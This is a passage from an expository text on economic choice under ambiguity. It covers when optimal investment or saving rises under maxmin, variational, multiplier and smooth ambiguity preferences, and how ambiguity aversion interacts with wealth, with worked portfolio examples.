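U(x̂,θ̂) + U(x,θ) ≥ U(x̂,θ) + U(x,θ̂),

which is supermodularity. The proof compares expected values under four distributions and never differentiates U, so it doesn't matter that U has a kink wherever the worst distribution changes. The best action rises on every menu, with no assumption about peaks. The same order also works for people who take a weighted average of the worst and best expected utilities, a model known as α-maxmin.

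The order is also necessary. If it fails, then for some supermodular v the gain from a higher action falls as θ rises. Subtracting the original gain from the payoff of the higher action makes the gain zero before the rise and negative after it, so even single crossing fails.

The order can rank two sets even if the new one does not lie entirely above the old one. For instance, it ranks sets that contain every distribution with a given mean. Suppose an investor knows only the mean of an asset's return and that the return lies between 0.5 and 2 per dollar. If she is risk averse, the worst case for any positive investment puts all the probability on 0.5 and 2. With log utility, she invests 50% of her wealth if the mean is 1.25 and 60% if it is 1.3. Dziewulski and Quah show that v is supermodular in the portfolio problem if relative risk aversion is below 1. This also holds for log utility, where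 relative risk aversion equals 1. In their saving example, by contrast, a maxmin saver with concave utility saves less when her beliefs about future income improve in this order, because extra savings are worth less when income is high.

### A cost for each distribution

Dziewulski and Quah extend their result to variational preferences by adding a requirement on cost: for any G and Ĝ, some suitable K and K̂ must satisfy

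c(K,θ) + c(K̂,θ̂) ≤ c(G,θ) + c(Ĝ,θ̂).

Proposition B1 of Raymond and Song reaches the same conclusion, that U is supermodular if v is, by differentiating U. It assumes that c is strictly convex in G, which makes the worst distribution unique. The slope of U in x is then the expected value of ∂v/∂x under that distribution. Two further assumptions make the worst distribution improve as θ rises:

- For any two distributions, the pair formed by taking the lower and the higher of their cumulative probabilities at each state costs no more in total than the original pair.
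- The extra cost of moving to a dominant distribution falls as θ rises.

Since ∂v/∂x rises with the state, the slope of U rises too.

Any cost function that satisfies these assumptions also satisfies Dziewulski and Quah's requirement, so B1 covers no new cases. B1 also excludes maxmin preferences, because their cost is zero throughout Λ and infinite outside it, and so is not strictly convex. If a maxmin investor thinks that q lies between 0.3 and 0.6, the worst case is 0.3 when she buys the asset and 0.6 when she sells it short. U has a kink at x = 0, and she stays out of the market at every level of wealth, much like the investors in the previous section who weight known probabilities.

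For multiplier preferences we can solve the minimisation explicitly. The worst distribution has a density proportional to g\*(s)e^(−v(s,x)/μ), and the value of the action is an increasing function of

−∫ e^(−v(s,x)/μ) dG\*(s).

This is an expected utility, so the expected-utility results apply. With log utility and μ = 1, the integrand is 1/z, so distrust of the best guess has the same effect as replacing ln z with −1/z. If the best guess is an even chance of 0.5 or 2, the investor invests 24% instead of 50%. Raymond and Song conclude that investment rises after any likelihood-ratio improvement in G\*, for any increasing utility function. First-order dominance is not enough, because an investor with utility −1/z may buy less after a first-order improvement (see the section on changing odds).

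### Several distributions with weights

In the smooth model, let θ affect ψ, so that −ψ11/ψ1 falls as θ rises. A higher θ then means less ambiguity aversion. Write Eλ for the expected utility of x under distribution λ. The slope of the objective is

U1(x,θ) = ∫ (∂v/∂x)·k(s,θ) ds, where k(s,θ) = ∫ ψ1(Eλ,θ) g(s;λ) π(λ) dλ.

The function k serves as a density. It gives extra weight to distributions under which the person does badly, because ψ1 is higher there.

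Suppose that g(s;λ) is log-supermodular, so that a higher λ means better returns in the likelihood-ratio sense. Eλ then rises with λ for an investor with a positive position. Because −ψ11/ψ1 falls with θ, ψ1(Eλ,θ) is log-supermodular in (λ,θ), which means a less ambiguity-averse investor puts relatively more weight on the better distributions. The product of ψ1 and g is therefore log-supermodular in (s,λ,θ), and averaging over λ leaves k log-supermodular in (s,θ). In the portfolio problem, ∂v/∂x = u\*1(z)(s − r) changes sign once, at s = r, so U1 is single crossing in θ by the aggregation lemma. If u\* and ψ are concave, U is concave in x and has a single peak. The best investment therefore rises as ambiguity aversion falls, provided the average return across all the distributions exceeds r.

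Raymond and Song derive a result from Gollier's *Portfolio Choices and Asset Prices* (2011) in this way. For example, suppose the investor has log utility, q is 0.4 or 0.6 with equal weight, and ψ(y) = −e^(−ay), where a higher a means more ambiguity aversion.

| | No ambiguity aversion | a = 10 | a = 40 | Maxmin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the good return on which she acts | 50% | 45% | 41% | 40% |
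| Share invested | 50% | 36% | 24% | 20% |

Gollier also found that, without such structure, greater ambiguity aversion can increase demand for the uncertain asset. Suppose the investor with utility −1/z gives equal weight to two possibilities: the asset pays 0.5 or 3 with equal chance, or it pays 0.5 or 10 with equal chance. She would invest 33% of her wealth if she were sure of the first and 29% if sure of the second. Without ambiguity aversion, she invests 31%. Ambiguity aversion shifts weight to the first possibility, which is worse for her, and so raises her investment. As a maxmin investor, she would invest 33%. The second distribution first-order dominates the first, but it is not a likelihood-ratio improvement, because it makes a return of 3 less likely relative to a return of 0.5.

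Alary and colleagues give a general rule that ambiguity aversion raises an action if a little more of the action is worth more under the distributions that are worse for the person. Ambiguity aversion therefore raises insurance cover against a single possible loss, since a higher chance of loss makes the person worse off and extra cover more valuable. But it lowers what the person would pay for a small reduction in the chance of loss, if the reduction is the same under every distribution. The benefit is then also the same under every distribution, while the payment lowers expected utility more under those that make a loss likely.

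### Wealth and ambiguity

Greater wealth changes both the utility of each return and the weight on each distribution. Cherbonnier and Gollier (2015), in *Decreasing aversion under ambiguity*, find that investment need not rise with wealth when people are ambiguity averse. Raymond and Song reproduce one of their positive results for the smooth model. If the distributions have the likelihood-ratio ranking and the average return exceeds r, two conditions are enough:

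1. Absolute risk aversion, −u\*11/u\*1, does not rise with money.
2. Absolute ambiguity aversion, −ψ11/ψ1, does not rise with expected utility.

The first condition works as it does with known odds. The second ensures that greater wealth does not make the investor more pessimistic. As w rises, ψ1(Eλ) falls at a proportional rate equal to ambiguity aversion at Eλ times r·E_λ[u\*1(z)]. Under better distributions, ambiguity aversion is no higher and average marginal utility is lower, so their weight falls proportionally less than the weight on worse ones, and k shifts towards high returns.

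The first condition is not enough by itself. Take the log investor who gives equal weight to q = 0.4 and q = 0.6, and let the slope of ψ drop to one-fifth of its value above the utility of a sure $114. With $100, she invests $50. At that investment, her position is worth about $99 to her under the worse distribution and $114 under the better one, just below the threshold, so both distributions get full weight. With $110, she invests only $33. The position is now worth about $111 under one distribution and $121 under the other, so the better distribution gets only a fifth of the weight of the worse one. (Rounding the kink in ψ slightly would barely change these amounts.)

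Cherbonnier and Gollier also study another definition of decreasing aversion, under which a person who becomes richer still accepts every uncertain prospect she would have accepted before. In the α-maxmin model, this holds exactly when u\* has decreasing absolute risk aversion. In the smooth model, both u\* and the composite function ψ(u\*(z)) must have decreasing absolute risk aversion.

In *Ambiguity aversion and wealth effects* (2022), Simone Cerreia-Vioglio, Fabio Maccheroni and Massimo Marinacci compare the same person's ambiguity aversion at different levels of wealth, to isolate how wealth changes her attitude to ambiguity. Their definition requires her to have constant absolute risk aversion when the odds are known, because otherwise a change in her attitude to risk could be mistaken for a change in her attitude to ambiguity. Cherbonnier and Gollier's conditions, in contrast, let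 both attitudes change together. Raymond and Song do not regard the 2022 results as directly comparable with their own, because the frameworks and assumptions differ.

The 2022 paper also provides a way to rule out maxmin and α-maxmin preferences. Investors with constant relative risk aversion have neither if the share they hold in an uncertain asset varies with wealth. The log investor with maxmin preferences in the first example holds 20% at any level of wealth, whereas the share held by the investor with the kinked ψ falls from 50% to 30%.

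Some experimental evidence suggests that ambiguity aversion declines with wealth. *Absolute and Relative Ambiguity Attitudes* (Fabbri, Principi and Stanca, 2024) cites a 2019 experiment by Aurélien Baillon and Laetitia Placido in which people tolerated ambiguity better as their welfare improved. The paper characterises such attitudes without assuming that people like to mix uncertain prospects, an assumption built into maxmin and variational preferences.
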